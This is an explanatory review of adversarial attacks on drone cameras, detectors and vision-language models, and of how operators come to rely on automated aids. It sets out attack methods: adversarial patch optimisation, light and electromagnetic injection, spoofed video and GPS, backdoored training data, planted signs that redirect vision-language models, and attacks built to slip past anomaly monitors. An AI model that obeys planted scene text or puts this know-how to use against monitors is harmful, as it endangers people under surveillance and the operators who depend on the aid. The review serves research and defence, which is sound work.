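# Adversarial attacks on drone sensing and operators' reliance on onboard automation

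## What does a drone's software do for its operator, and what does relying on it mean?

An unmanned aerial vehicle (UAV), or drone, is an aircraft with no pilot on board that an operator flies or supervises from elsewhere, usually in front of a screen. Armed forces, police and companies use drones to watch roads, borders and pipelines, and the cameras produce more video than people can watch closely. Many surveillance systems therefore include software that finds vehicles and people, draws a box around each and follows it as it moves. Onboard automation is software, on the drone or in its control station, that detects, tracks, navigates or steers. The part that advises the operator, for example by marking a suspected vehicle, is called the aid.

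An adversary can interfere with a drone's camera image or with the software's interpretation of it. Such an attack matters most when the operator has stopped checking the software, and operators have good reasons to stop checking an aid that has worked well for months. Researchers have mostly studied attacks on vision models separately from how people use unreliable aids. No published experiment seems to have measured how operators rely on a drone's vision during a real attack on it, so any account of how they would behave must be inferred from these separate studies.

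### From the scene to the screen

A drone's camera is pointed at a pickup truck parked under trees beside a dirt road two kilometres away. Sunlight reflects off the truck, passes between the leaves and enters the lens. The camera hangs in a gimbal, a motorised mount that keeps the view steady when the aircraft shakes. Behind the lens, an image sensor turns the light into a grid of numbers, often millions per frame.

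A detector, usually a neural network, takes that grid and outputs a list of candidate boxes, each with a label such as "vehicle" and a score between 0 and 1. The software discards low-scoring boxes. A tracker links the remaining boxes from one frame to the next, so the truck keeps its box when it drives off. A radio link carries the compressed video and the boxes to the control station (in some systems the video is sent first and the detector runs on the ground). The screen shows the boxes over the video, and the operator judges whether there is a truck and whether it matters.

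Operators see the final output of this process but little of the steps before it. They will notice a frozen frame or a camera pointing at the sky, but they cannot see the grid of numbers or the discarded boxes. They see the scores only if a designer chose to display them. Otherwise, a patch of forest without a box looks the same whether the detector scored it 0.02 or just below the threshold for drawing a box.

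Operators have little besides the screen to make up for this. Grindley, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding automation surprise*, interviewed nine pilots of medium and large drones, five of them from the Royal Air Force, about moments when they or the system had to intervene. The display was often their only source of current information about the aircraft, and stale or incorrect sensor data could go unnoticed. One pilot complained that information reached the display through "a series of computers, conversions, operating systems". These pilots were describing failed airspeed sensors, engines and radio links, so the finding applies to camera images only by analogy. With video, unlike an airspeed reading, the operator can look at the scene and judge that the software's box is wrong, but this takes time.

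### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

The software discards any box that scores below the decision threshold, which somebody has to choose. Suppose the detector scores eight patches of forest. Four hide trucks, with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The other four contain only shadows, with scores of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1.

With the threshold at 0.75, the aid boxes two of the four trucks and misses the other two. With the threshold at 0.35, it boxes all four trucks but also two of the shadows, which are false alarms. It classifies six of the eight patches correctly at either setting, so it is "75 per cent reliable" in both cases, although the first setting leaves half the trucks unmarked and the second wastes the operator's time on shadows. A single reliability figure is therefore of little use until someone splits it into misses and false alarms.

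Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Reducing both requires a more sensitive detector, meaning one that is better at giving trucks higher scores than shadows. In the example, the two groups' scores overlap between 0.4 and 0.7, and a sensitive enough detector would separate them so that a threshold could be set between them.

Experimenters use the threshold to vary the kind of error while holding overall reliability still. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, gave two groups an aid that was right 60 per cent of the time. One group's aid had a low threshold and produced false alerts, the other's a high threshold and produced misses. (It monitored the health of the aircraft's systems; the participants did the ground surveillance themselves.)

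### One operator, several drones

In 2017, operating one military drone still took three or four people, according to Lin (2017) in *The Impact of Automation and Stress on Human Performance in UAV Operation*, and the US Air Force wanted one person to manage several aircraft instead. Crandall, Cummings and Nehme (2009), in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, had already described automation as making this possible. This is a form of supervisory control, in which the automation does the continuous work and a person monitors it and steps in at intervals.

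Railways have worked like this for decades. In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) watched experienced British signallers whose software sets train routes. The signallers monitor the software and briefly force or block a decision when they expect a bad one, but they rarely switch it off altogether.

In Lin's simulation, 101 students each managed four drones for an hour. They had 30 seconds to count the diamonds among about twenty symbols laid over an aerial image, and 20 seconds to decide whether software had correctly marked hostile tanks in a degraded picture. Meanwhile, they rerouted aircraft, answered questions in a chat window and clicked on warning lights. Tasks arrived at six a minute in the quiet condition and fourteen a minute in the busy one. Wohleber and colleagues (2019) say in *Vigilance and Automation* that this switching between subtasks distinguishes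 multi-drone work from the standard laboratory test of sustained attention, in which people watch for one kind of signal.

An operator who divides a minute equally between four video feeds can watch each for fifteen seconds, or less if they also check the chat window. Only the software is processing each feed for the other forty-five seconds, so an aid can be worth having even if it is not very good. Balfe and colleagues describe earlier experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant in which people turned to automation with low reliability once they could no longer manage the plant by hand.

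Designers also choose what happens when the operator does nothing. Lin compared two common arrangements. Under management by consent, the software highlights an answer and the operator accepts or changes it. Under management by exception, the software acts on its own answer when time runs out, unless the operator has picked another. An operator who is busy with a different drone therefore accepts the software's answer by default.

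### Trust, reliance and silence

Researchers in this field treat trust as an attitude and usually measure it by questionnaire. Lin uses a common definition by John Lee and Katrina See, in which trust is the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of letting an aid's output decide what one does or where one looks. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on AI advice, insist on distinguishing the two because people can rely heavily on a system they distrust or rely little on one they trust.

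An operator can report little trust in an aid and still rely on it heavily. For example, one operator might rate her trust in an aid at two out of seven, but have four feeds to cover and accept every box it draws without zooming in. Her colleague might rate the same aid six out of seven, but have one feed and a quiet night, so he inspects every box and also scans the ground where the aid has drawn none. The first operator would be much easier for an adversary to fool, despite her lower trust score.

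The pilots whom Grindley and colleagues interviewed described something like the first case. They often said they had no choice but to carry on with the automation when something went wrong, because they could not fly the aircraft by hand. Lin measured both trust and reliance and found almost no relation between them. The correlation between a student's trust in the aid for a task and the share of its recommendations the student followed was 0.12 for the image task and 0.09 for the tank task, neither distinguishable from zero. The students used the aid for only an hour, and its reliability stayed at 80 per cent throughout, so they may have had little reason to differ in how much they trusted it. Even so, a supervisor would have learned next to nothing from the questionnaires about whether operators were checking the boxes. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Developing trustworthy artificial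 intelligence*, add that questionnaires cannot track changes in trust, which is a drawback when studying a sudden failure.

Reliance has two parts, a distinction that goes back to Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. Compliance means acting when the aid signals, as when a box appears and the operator zooms in. The other part means taking no precautions when the aid does not signal. Meyer calls this "reliance", but that word also covers the whole, so "reliance on silence" is clearer. Misses cause harm when operators rely on silence and do not search without a box, while false alarms cause harm when operators comply and examine a shadow.

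Calibration is the match between an operator's trust in or reliance on an aid and the aid's reliability. Balfe and colleagues describe the two errors of trust as overtrust and undertrust. The corresponding errors of behaviour are over-reliance, following the aid when it is wrong, and under-reliance, ignoring it when it is right. Balfe and colleagues also note that an aid may be competent in some circumstances and poor in others, so the operator has to recognise when it is competent.

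An operator needs to know which of an aid's answers to reject, not just how often the aid is right. Suppose an aid answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80 per cent of the time, and an operator follows it on a random 80 per cent of them and does the opposite on the rest. The operator will be right on 68 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), which is worse than if they had always followed the aid.

### Two ways to count reliance

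Experiments commonly use two behavioural measures of reliance. For both, the participant answers alone, sees the aid's answer, then gives a final one. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) give the formulas in *Knowing About Knowing*. The reliance fraction, which they call the agreement fraction, is the share of all final decisions that match the aid's answer. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed their answer to match the aid's.

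Here are ten invented decisions by one operator about whether a picture contains a vehicle.

| Picture | Truth | Operator's first answer | Aid | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | vehicle | vehicle | vehicle | vehicle |
| 2 | none | none | none | none |
| 3 | vehicle | none | vehicle | vehicle |
| 4 | none | none | none | none |
| 5 | none | none | vehicle | vehicle |
| 6 | vehicle | vehicle | vehicle | vehicle |
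| 7 | vehicle | vehicle | none | none |
| 8 | none | none | none | none |
| 9 | vehicle | none | vehicle | none |
| 10 | vehicle | none | none | none |

The operator's final answer matches the aid's on every picture except 9, so the reliance fraction is 9/10, or 0.9. The operator initially disagreed with the aid on pictures 3, 5, 7 and 9 and switched to its answer on three of those four, so the switch fraction is 3/4, or 0.75.

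Now take a second operator who disagreed on only one picture and stuck to the original answer. That operator's reliance fraction is also 0.9, with a switch fraction of zero. The aid changed nothing. High agreement may just mean that the person and the software both found the pictures easy. In the experiment behind *Why not both?* (2023), participants rated their own reliance below three out of seven in 29 per cent of the trials where they and the model agreed. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, go further and leave agreement out of the definition. Their reliance level is the probability that the person's choice *a* equals the aid's answer, given that the aid's answer differs from the person's own:

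γ = Pr[*a* = *y*ᴬᴵ | *y*ᴬᴵ ≠ *y*ᴴ]

Neither fraction shows whether the operator should have followed the aid. The operator in the table was right on seven pictures alone, and so was the aid, but the final answers are right on only six. Following the aid corrected the operator's answer on picture 3 but made the answers on pictures 5 and 7 wrong. Raees and Papangelis describe a newer pair of measures that captures this. Relative AI reliance is how often the person switched to the aid's answer when the person was wrong and the aid was right, which happened here in one case out of two. Relative self-reliance is how often the person kept their own answer when they were right and the aid was wrong. The operator did so in neither of the two cases, which is a bad sign in anyone who might face an attack.

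These measures are hard to apply to surveillance because, when the boxes are on live video from the start, the operator never gives a first answer, so there is no switch to count. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 asked for a first answer and 20 used novices. Lin instead measured the share of recommendations that students followed. Under management by consent, however, the total included tasks that timed out, so an overloaded student who never answered would look less reliant. Measured reliance was slightly lower in the busy condition (73 against 75.5 per cent), but students also left more than twice as many items unopened, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that they were checking more carefully.

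### How an attack differs from a fault

Aids also fail without an adversary, because of fog, a dirty lens, or a type of truck missing from the detector's training images. These faults cluster at dusk or in bad weather, so an operator can learn the pattern and look more carefully in those conditions. An adversary can choose to attack on a clear afternoon, when the operator has less reason to look carefully, and can also choose the target and the kind of error. The adversary might cause a miss to exploit the operator's trust that no alert means no target, or a run of false alarms to draw the operator's attention elsewhere.

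An aid's past reliability predicts less when someone is trying to deceive it. Suppose an aid has correctly marked 490 of the last 500 vehicles. That 98 per cent is a fair estimate of its reliability on the next ordinary vehicle. It is a weaker guide to a truck that someone has spent a month preparing to get past the aid, because the record comes from vehicles that were not prepared in this way. If the aid gets that truck wrong, its record becomes 490 out of 501, which still rounds to 98 per cent.

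Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, model the timing of an attack. A simulated person does a series of tasks with an aid and has a reliance score that rises after good outputs and falls after bad ones. The person follows the aid when the score is above a cut-off and decides alone when it is below. The adversary can attack once in *n* tasks. The error on the attacked task is *e*ᴬ, and the ordinary error rates are *e*ᴴ for the person and *e*ᴹ for the aid. If the attack comes first, the person stops following the aid from then on, and the average error is (*e*ᴬ + (*n* − 1)*e*ᴴ)/*n*. If it comes last, the person has followed the aid until then, and the average error is (*e*ᴬ + (*n* − 1)*e*ᴹ)/*n*.

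In their simulation, the person errs on 10 per cent of tasks and the aid on 20 per cent. With ten tasks and one attack that always succeeds, striking first gives an average error of 0.19 and striking last gives 0.28. The attack does equal damage in both cases, and the whole gap comes from the nine ordinary tasks, on which the person does better without the aid. If the two error rates were swapped, striking first would cause more errors, because an early attack would make the person stop relying on the more accurate aid. The average doesn't matter to someone who only wants to hide one truck. In the model, that attack works if the person is following the aid when it lands, and a run of correct outputs keeps the person following. With two attacks, the best of the plans they compare is to space them out so that trust can recover in between.

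An attack can also target an operator's reliance on a model without reducing the model's accuracy. *When AI Persuades* (2026) reports an experiment with more than 200 people in which manipulated explanations accompanied an AI's answers, and trust scores did not fall substantially. Fan and colleagues had no human participants, so their timing result depends on whether real operators gain and lose trust as the equation predicts. They searched a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial attacks from 2021 to 2025 and found only nine that dealt meaningfully with human factors.

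## Where can an adversary corrupt what a drone sees?

An adversary who wants to hide the pickup truck can tamper with the scene, the light on its way to the lens, the image sensor or its mount, the radio link, or the detector. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots controlled by large AI models, classifies each sensor attack by the earliest signal it distorts, even if the damage appears at a later stage. That rule suits drones too, because the point of entry largely determines what access the adversary needs and what the operator can notice.

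An attack can make the detector miss an object or draw a box where there is no object. It can also move an object's box, shift the tracker to something else, or change an object's label.

### Patterns and decoys in the scene

The simplest attacks need no access to the drone, only an object placed in the camera's view. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern computed to make a vision model miss or misidentify objects. A detector scores a truck using all the pixels in and around it, so the right pattern on the roof can lower the score below the detection threshold and remove the box that marks the truck on the operator's screen. The operator would still see the truck, with an odd panel on its roof, but no box around it.

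The adversary needs a model to test the pattern on while computing it. They know everything about the target model in a white-box attack, but in a black-box attack they don't know its internals and have to query it or practise on a similar one. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) cites a demonstration against aerial detectors at different heights and light levels. Still, a physical attack has to keep working despite changes in viewing angle, distance and camera exposure, and *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* rates the real-world evidence for attacks on robots' sensors as weaker than the digital evidence.

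A decoy, such as a plywood truck, is a cruder method. It looks like a target, so the detector and often the operator mistake it for a real one.

Changing the scene can also displace the drone. Some small drones hold their position with a downward camera that measures how the texture of the ground moves across the picture, a method called optical flow. If an adversary moves that texture, the software registers the movement as drift and steers to cancel it. The drone would then move out of position while the operator's picture looked ordinary. Davidson, Wu and colleagues demonstrated the attack on two consumer drones in *Controlling UAVs with Sensor Input Spoofing Attacks* (2016) and proposed a defence that gives less weight to motion readings that disagree with the rest.

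### Written text that a model obeys

Some newer drones use vision-language models, which take in pictures and text together. *Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) surveys the work on drones that carry out requests in ordinary language. A few of these models turn pictures directly into flight commands. *AerialVLA* (2026), for example, takes a front view and a downward view and outputs continuous control signals through to landing. It has no separate object detector, so the operator of such a drone may have no bounding boxes to check.

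Writing in the scene can mislead vision-language models. Many of them build on CLIP or similar software, which places pictures and words in one shared numerical space. A photograph of a boulder lands near the word "boulder", but a sign on the boulder reading "truck" moves the photograph towards "truck". *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites work that traced the effect to components in CLIP's later layers that pass written words into its summary of the picture. It also cites a benchmark of 99 vision-language models, whose accuracy fell by an average of 26 per cent when misleading text was present.

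Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, used signs to change what a drone does. In one task the drone had to make an emergency landing on either an empty roof or a crowded one. GPT-4o never chose the crowded roof until the adversary put a sign on it, and then chose it 73 per cent of the time. In another task the program CloudTrack was looking for a Santa Cruz police patrol car. When a civilian car had the department's name on top, GPT-4o identified it as the target in 92 per cent of cases. The signs worked almost as well on pictures that the researchers had not used to design them (71 and 91 per cent).

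The adversary in these tests could see only the model's answers but knew its task and its developer's instructions. The drone results come from images and a simulator. For a physical test, the researchers showed printed signs to a small ground robot whose path was blocked. GPT-4o gave the command to proceed in more than 87 per cent of cases with a sign, compared with about 4 per cent without one. In one case where a sign was shown and the model gave that command, its explanation mentioned the risk of a collision and then cited the sign as evidence that it was safe to proceed.

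An operator watching the video would also see the sign and might wonder about it. But the operator may not be able to read it, because signs in Chinese and Spanish also worked in a test on a driving system.

Plain text is less dangerous than these figures suggest. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, overlaid instructions on pictures and tested whether seven models followed the text or the user. Most of the models could read the text but often ignored it when planning. GPT-5 ignored nearly all of it, including helpful warnings. Ignoring text is a poor defence because a drone about to land should obey a genuine "keep clear" sign. The model receives both genuine and planted signs as pixels, which don't show who put the signs there.

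Chang and colleagues propose having one model report the text and another decide whether it should override the user. With this arrangement, GPT-5 followed 97 per cent of the helpful text, up from 4 per cent, and none of the misleading text. The published breakdowns mostly cover image editing and household tasks, though the test set also includes emergency landings. GPT-4o and GPT-5 are now old models, so neither paper's results are strong evidence about a drone built in late 2026. Uncertainty about who wrote a sign will remain a problem for any model that has to obey some signs.

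Text in a scene can also do harm without changing the model's answer. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) examines text that makes a model reason for longer, which delays the robot's decision.

### The light path

An adversary with a line of sight to the camera can shine light into it. A bright beam saturates the pixels it reaches, and a truck in that part of the image disappears into white glare for both the operator and the detector. Fainter light can act more selectively. It reflects between the pieces of glass in the lens and forms ghostly shapes in the image, which a classifier may label as objects. *GhostImage* (2020) distinguishes this attack from projecting light onto the object, and notes that earlier remote attacks on cameras had only blinded them.

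Light can also make objects appear at the wrong distance. Stereo cameras judge distance from how far an object shifts between the left and right pictures. *DoubleStar* (2021) used projected light to make a DJI drone's stereo camera register false obstacles at distances from half a metre to 16 metres, the full range of its obstacle-avoidance system. The attack worked from at most 15 metres away, so it threatens a drone flying low between buildings more than one watching a road from two kilometres. The operator would see bright patches and an aircraft braking for no obvious reason.

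These attacks get past some ordinary security measures, such as encrypting the video. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), another survey of robot security, points out that a signal aimed at a camera corrupts the data before any digital processing.

### The image sensor and the camera mount

A cable or circuit track carries the picture from the image sensor to the processor as small voltages. The metal also acts as an antenna, so a strong radio signal nearby adds its own voltages, which the processor turns into pixels. The adversary does not have to touch the camera or even see it, since radio waves can pass through walls and casings.

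Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, used this method to lay translucent bands of colour over street scenes, then ran six detectors on the pictures. For one small detector, the share of real objects found fell from 75 to 56 per cent, while the share of its boxes that were correct rose from 74 to 81 per cent. The interference had mainly made it miss objects. A larger detector, Faster R-CNN, found almost as many objects as before.

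An operator would notice the coloured bands, though they might blame a faulty camera. The equipment was also on a laboratory bench, only centimetres from the camera's cable, and these conditions are very different from those of an attack on a drone in flight.

Those experiments used a CMOS sensor, the most common type today. With the older CCD type, an adversary can control the effect of interference more finely and can add a false object to the picture. But *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors* (2021) explains that an adversary who cannot see the camera's output cannot synchronise the signal with it, which limits how closely the false image can match the intended one.

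Many image sensors have some pixels covered so that no light reaches them. These should read nearly black whatever the scene, so they can reveal electromagnetic signal injection. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that raises an alarm when the covered pixels become too bright. In the best case, with the alarm threshold set to make the miss and false-alarm rates equal, both were 2.7 per cent. To go undetected, an adversary must leave the covered pixels undisturbed in every image row they alter. If they have a 90 per cent chance of doing so in each row, and the rows are independent, their chance over 50 rows is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent.

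Sound can disturb the gimbal, the motorized mount that holds the camera. The gimbal's gyroscope senses rotation with a small vibrating part. Certain sounds make this part vibrate as if the camera were turning, and the motors then turn the camera to correct a rotation that never happened. *Banshee* (Li, Brewington and colleagues, 2026) uses this drift to confuse trackers, which rely on objects moving only a little between frames. When the view shifts, a different object may appear where the target should be, and the tracker's box moves to that object.

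The attack could be used in two ways. In a takeover, a drone stops following its owner and follows the adversary. In an escape, a suspect under surveillance gets away because the drone follows someone else. The attack switched or lost the target in more than nine out of ten trials, but its most reliable form requires someone to attach a device to the drone beforehand, for example during maintenance. The adversary also needs an identical gimbal to practise on and has to track the drone and the people below it during the attack. The operator would see the view drift and then a steady box around the wrong person.

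### The video link

An adversary can listen to the radio link, block it or change what it carries. Listening doesn't change the video the operator sees. *UAV Traffic Management* (2022) notes that some drones transmit video in old, unprotected analogue television formats, so anyone with a suitable receiver can watch. In 2016 Israeli authorities arrested a man on suspicion of obtaining surveillance video from Israeli drones between 2011 and 2014. According to the textbook chapter *Case Studies in Risk for UAS*, he may have broken through the drones' protections or picked up the transmissions with an antenna. The chapter also stresses that copying a broadcast is hard to detect. An adversary who can watch the video learns which roads the drone covers and when its camera is pointed elsewhere.

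Jamming overwhelms the signal with radio noise. The video breaks up or freezes, which hides every object at once but is hard to overlook. If the jamming also cuts the control link, the drone may hover, fly home or land, depending on how its autopilot is set up, as Sharifi and colleagues describe.

An adversary can replace a drone's footage with a clear picture of something that is not happening, such as an earlier recording of an empty road. Substituted footage can hide, invent or move anything, but the adversary has to break into the link or the drone's own computer. *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (2025) describes attackers who reach the flight controller and replace the live view, often to make the drone land where they can steal it. *A Survey on Security and Privacy Issues of UAVs* (2021) describes tampering at the point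 where the onboard operating system requests video. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists an attack that intercepts the camera's data earlier, before the operating system processes it.

If the detector runs on the drone and an adversary replaces only the video on the radio link, the detector's boxes will no longer match the picture. The operator might see a box over an empty road, for example. If the detector runs on the ground, it processes the false video, so its boxes will match what the operator sees.

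### The model itself

Detectors can fail because of changes too small for a person to see. Suppose a detector scored a picture by adding up 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of plus or minus 0.001. Changing every pixel by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, would be very hard to see. Random changes would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.001. But if every change had the sign that lowers the score, the score would drop by 0.1. A truck that scored 0.4 would then fall below a detection threshold of 0.35. Real detectors are more complex than this but have a similar weakness.

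The adversary has to change the pixels after the camera has captured them, so they need access to the link or the onboard computer. With that access, they can hide, invent or displace objects while the operator sees a normal picture. They could instead replace the whole video, but then they would have to produce a believable false scene.

Attackers also need to know how to change each pixel. When Chang and colleagues computed changes for a model whose internals they knew, about 94 per cent of the misleading instructions succeeded. The same changes worked in at most 14 per cent of cases on a second open model and about 1 per cent on GPT-4o. *AdvNav* (2026) disrupted navigation models in 11 indoor scenes without using their internals, by adjusting the pixels according to how the models behaved.

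An adversary can also interfere before the drone flies by poisoning the pictures used to train the detector. They add a small mark, called a trigger, to some of the pictures and falsify the labels, which leaves a backdoor in the trained detector. *BadDet+* (2026) describes the two main kinds of backdoor for detectors. The detector either mislabels objects that carry the trigger or fails to detect them. In the second case, the operator would see a truck with a small coloured square on it but no detection box around it.

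To plant a backdoor in a drone's detector, an adversary needs access to the supply chain. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) lists outsourced data, outsourced training and ready-made models as possible points of access. *DETOUR* (2026) defines a backdoored detector as one that behaves normally on clean data, so ordinary testing is unlikely to find the backdoor. But poisoning is not always dependable. *BadDet+* reports that existing attacks still failed in some cases after a large increase in the share of poisoned images, and that earlier researchers had tested triggers only in fixed positions.

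### Pictures that look wrong and pictures that look normal

For an operator, the practical difference between these attacks is whether the picture itself gives anything away.

| Attack | Main effect on objects | What a person sees |
|---|---|---|
| **Spoils the picture for people too** | | |
| Bright light into the lens | Hides | Glare |
| Radio interference with the sensor | Mostly hides | Stripes, coloured bands or noise |
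| Sound aimed at the camera mount | Displaces | A drifting view |
| Jamming of the video link | Hides everything | A broken or frozen picture |
| **Leaves the picture normal, fools only the software** | | |
| Adversarial patch | Hides or relabels | The true scene, with an odd pattern |
| Written sign | Relabels or misdirects | The true scene, with a sign |
| Altered pixels | Hides, invents or displaces | The true scene |
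| Poisoned training data | Hides or relabels | The true scene, with a small mark |
| **Looks normal, can fool people and software** | | |
| Decoy | Invents | A convincing false object |
| Substituted footage | Hides, invents or displaces | A convincing false scene |

An attack that hides a truck only from the software depends on the operator trusting the lack of an alert, since the truck is still visible on the screen. If the attacker substitutes the footage, searching the picture is little use because the truck isn't in it, and the operator would need evidence from a source other than the camera.

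### When the picture conflicts with the other sensors

The drone itself has some of that evidence. A satellite receiver gives its position, and an inertial measurement unit (IMU) measures its acceleration and rotation. The flight software predicts each sensor's next reading and compares it with the actual one. A large difference suggests a fault or an attack.

A false picture can conflict with a drone's other position readings. Suppose a drone is hovering above a vehicle, and an adversary alters the video so that the vehicle appears a metre to the left. The drone flies left to centre it. The satellite and motion readings record the drone's real position, while the picture is consistent with a different one.

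Khazraei, Meng and Pajic (2023), in *Stealthy Perception-based Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, asked whether an adversary could avoid the conflict by falsifying the picture and the other readings together. They define an attack as ε-stealthy if, for every possible detector of attacks,

*p*ᵀᴰ ≤ *p*ᶠᴬ + ε

where *p*ᵀᴰ is the probability of an alarm during the attack and *p*ᶠᴬ is the probability of a false alarm in normal flight. If ε is zero, an alarm is no more likely during an attack than at any other time, so it tells the operator nothing.

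In a simulator test, a drone followed a moving vehicle or landed on it, guided by a printed marker on the vehicle's roof. A statistical test and a neural network monitored the readings for attacks, each with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. When the adversary falsified only the images, the detectors soon caught the attack. In one of the two tasks, the statistical test raised an alarm 79 per cent of the time when the drone was 0.4 metres off course, and every time at 0.6 metres or more.

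When the adversary falsified the pictures and the other readings consistently, the alarm rate stayed at about 1 per cent. Meanwhile the drone strayed three metres in the following task and one metre in the landing task, at which point the vehicle left the camera's view. The adversary had to increase the error slowly enough to match how the aircraft can really move. A larger initial error raised the detection rate to between 26 and 79 per cent, depending on the task and detector.

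This early result assumed a very capable adversary who could read and replace the video and sensor data live and had a good model of how the aircraft flies. A square marker against a known background is also much easier to fake than a forest with trucks in it, though image-generating software has improved a lot since 2023.

Later work has relaxed some of these assumptions but has not repeated the whole experiment. *Black-box Stealthy GPS Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2024) studies an adversary who sends false satellite data without knowing the drone's internals. *Sensor Deprivation Attacks for Stealthy UAV Manipulation* (2024) reports that changing the settings of a drone's sensors could stall its position estimate, push it more than 30 metres off its planned path and evade current attack detectors.

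Cross-checking works well against an adversary who controls only the camera picture. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) compared a robot arm's camera picture with the arm's own position readings. An adversarial patch cut the arm's successes from 19 in 20 attempts to 5 in 20. With the check added, the arm succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts, and the check detected the attack in all 20. The same principle applies to a drone, but the check would be harder to build because a drone moves through a changing landscape. Sharifi and colleagues warn that such checks fail when an adversary makes all the inputs agree.

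### False positions and the lost RQ-170

An adversary can also falsify a drone's satellite positioning, either separately from its imagery or in combination with it. GPS jamming overpowers the faint satellite signals so that the receiver can't determine its position, while GPS spoofing sends counterfeit signals that make it calculate a wrong one. Crude spoofing makes the position jump, which is easy to detect, so a careful spoofer starts by matching the real signals and then shifts the position slowly. Sharifi and colleagues cite reports from 2015 and 2016 that spoofing had interfered with US border drones.

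False imagery corrupts the picture and leaves the position correct, while GPS spoofing does the reverse. During GPS spoofing, the operator sees a real truck on a real road, and the aid may mark the truck correctly, but the map shows it in the wrong place. The operator might notice that the road in the picture does not match the map.

The best-known suspected case of spoofing is the loss of a US Lockheed Martin RQ-170 Sentinel surveillance drone, which had been operating over Afghanistan near the Iranian border. In December 2011 Iran displayed the drone and said it had captured it by cyber warfare. *Case Studies in Risk for UAS* lists GPS spoofing, intrusion into the control system and physical damage among the explanations the US and Iranian governments have given. It adds that the drone may have failed and crash-landed where Iranians reached it first. Because the cause is disputed, the case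 does not prove that spoofing can capture a military drone, and none of these explanations involves a false image.

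## How well do attacks on aerial detection and tracking work outdoors?

Published success rates for attacks on aerial vision range from almost zero to 100 per cent, and much of the difference comes from how researchers test them. Some researchers add a pattern to a photograph with software, while others print it, put it on a car and film it from above. Not all of them compare the pattern with a plain sheet of the same size.

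### How a patch is computed

An adversary who wants the pickup truck to go undetected needs a detector to practise on and aerial photographs of vehicles. A program pastes a rectangle of random colours onto the vehicles' roofs in the photographs and runs the detector. It then works out which small change of colour in each pixel of the rectangle would lower the detector's scores, and makes those changes. It repeats this process thousands of times without altering the detector.

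A pattern fitted to a single photograph would probably fail on another where the truck is turned or in shade. So the program randomly rotates, resizes, brightens and dims the pattern, and looks for colours that lower the score on average across these variations.

The pattern also has to survive printing. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, added two penalties for this. In simplified form, their program looks for the pattern *P* that minimises

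average of *S*(*P*) + δ · NPS(*P*) + γ · TV(*P*)

*S* is the highest "objectness" score in the picture, where objectness is the detector's score for whether a box contains any object. NPS, the non-printability score, adds up how far each pixel's colour is from the nearest printable colour. TV, or total variation, adds up the colour differences between neighbouring pixels, so it penalises fine texture. The weights δ and γ set how much each penalty counts.

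Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, used the same objective and varied the penalty on texture. Without the penalty, their pattern lowered the detector's scores by 33 per cent on average in digital tests. A moderate penalty increased the reduction to about 80 per cent. A very strong one limited it to 47 per cent, because the pattern had faded to almost a single colour.

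### Why height blurs a pattern

Each pixel in an aerial picture records the average colour of a small square of ground. If that square is 5 centimetres wide, a panel 2 metres square on a truck fills 40 × 40 pixels, or 1,600. At twice the height with the same lens, the panel fills only 20 × 20 pixels, or 400.

Fine detail disappears. If the panel has red and green stripes one centimetre wide, each pixel averages about five of them and records a muddy brown. Stripes show up only if they are at least about as wide as the patch of ground each pixel covers, so the adversary has to use coarse blotches, and coarser ones the higher the drone flies.

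*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) builds this limit into the program that computes the patch. It tests the patches in a simulated city, partly on segmentation models, which label every pixel as vehicle, road and so on instead of drawing boxes. With the camera looking almost straight down, a roof patch made one such model lose the vehicle in 69 per cent of cases at heights of 19 to 30 metres. The rate was 18 per cent at 30 to 40 metres, 7 per cent at 40 to 50 metres and 4 per cent above that. Each figure rests on only 55 to 68 views of three vehicles, so it is uncertain how steeply the rate falls with height, but the blurring would be expected to make it fall.

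The same patch's success also depended on the viewing angle. It worked in 29 per cent of cases when the camera was within 10 degrees of the vertical and in none beyond 60 degrees. A drone 500 metres above the ground and two kilometres from the truck would see it about 76 degrees from the vertical, so a pattern on the roof would look squashed to a quarter of its length. A longer lens could restore the detail lost to distance but would not change the angle.

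### Patches on real cars

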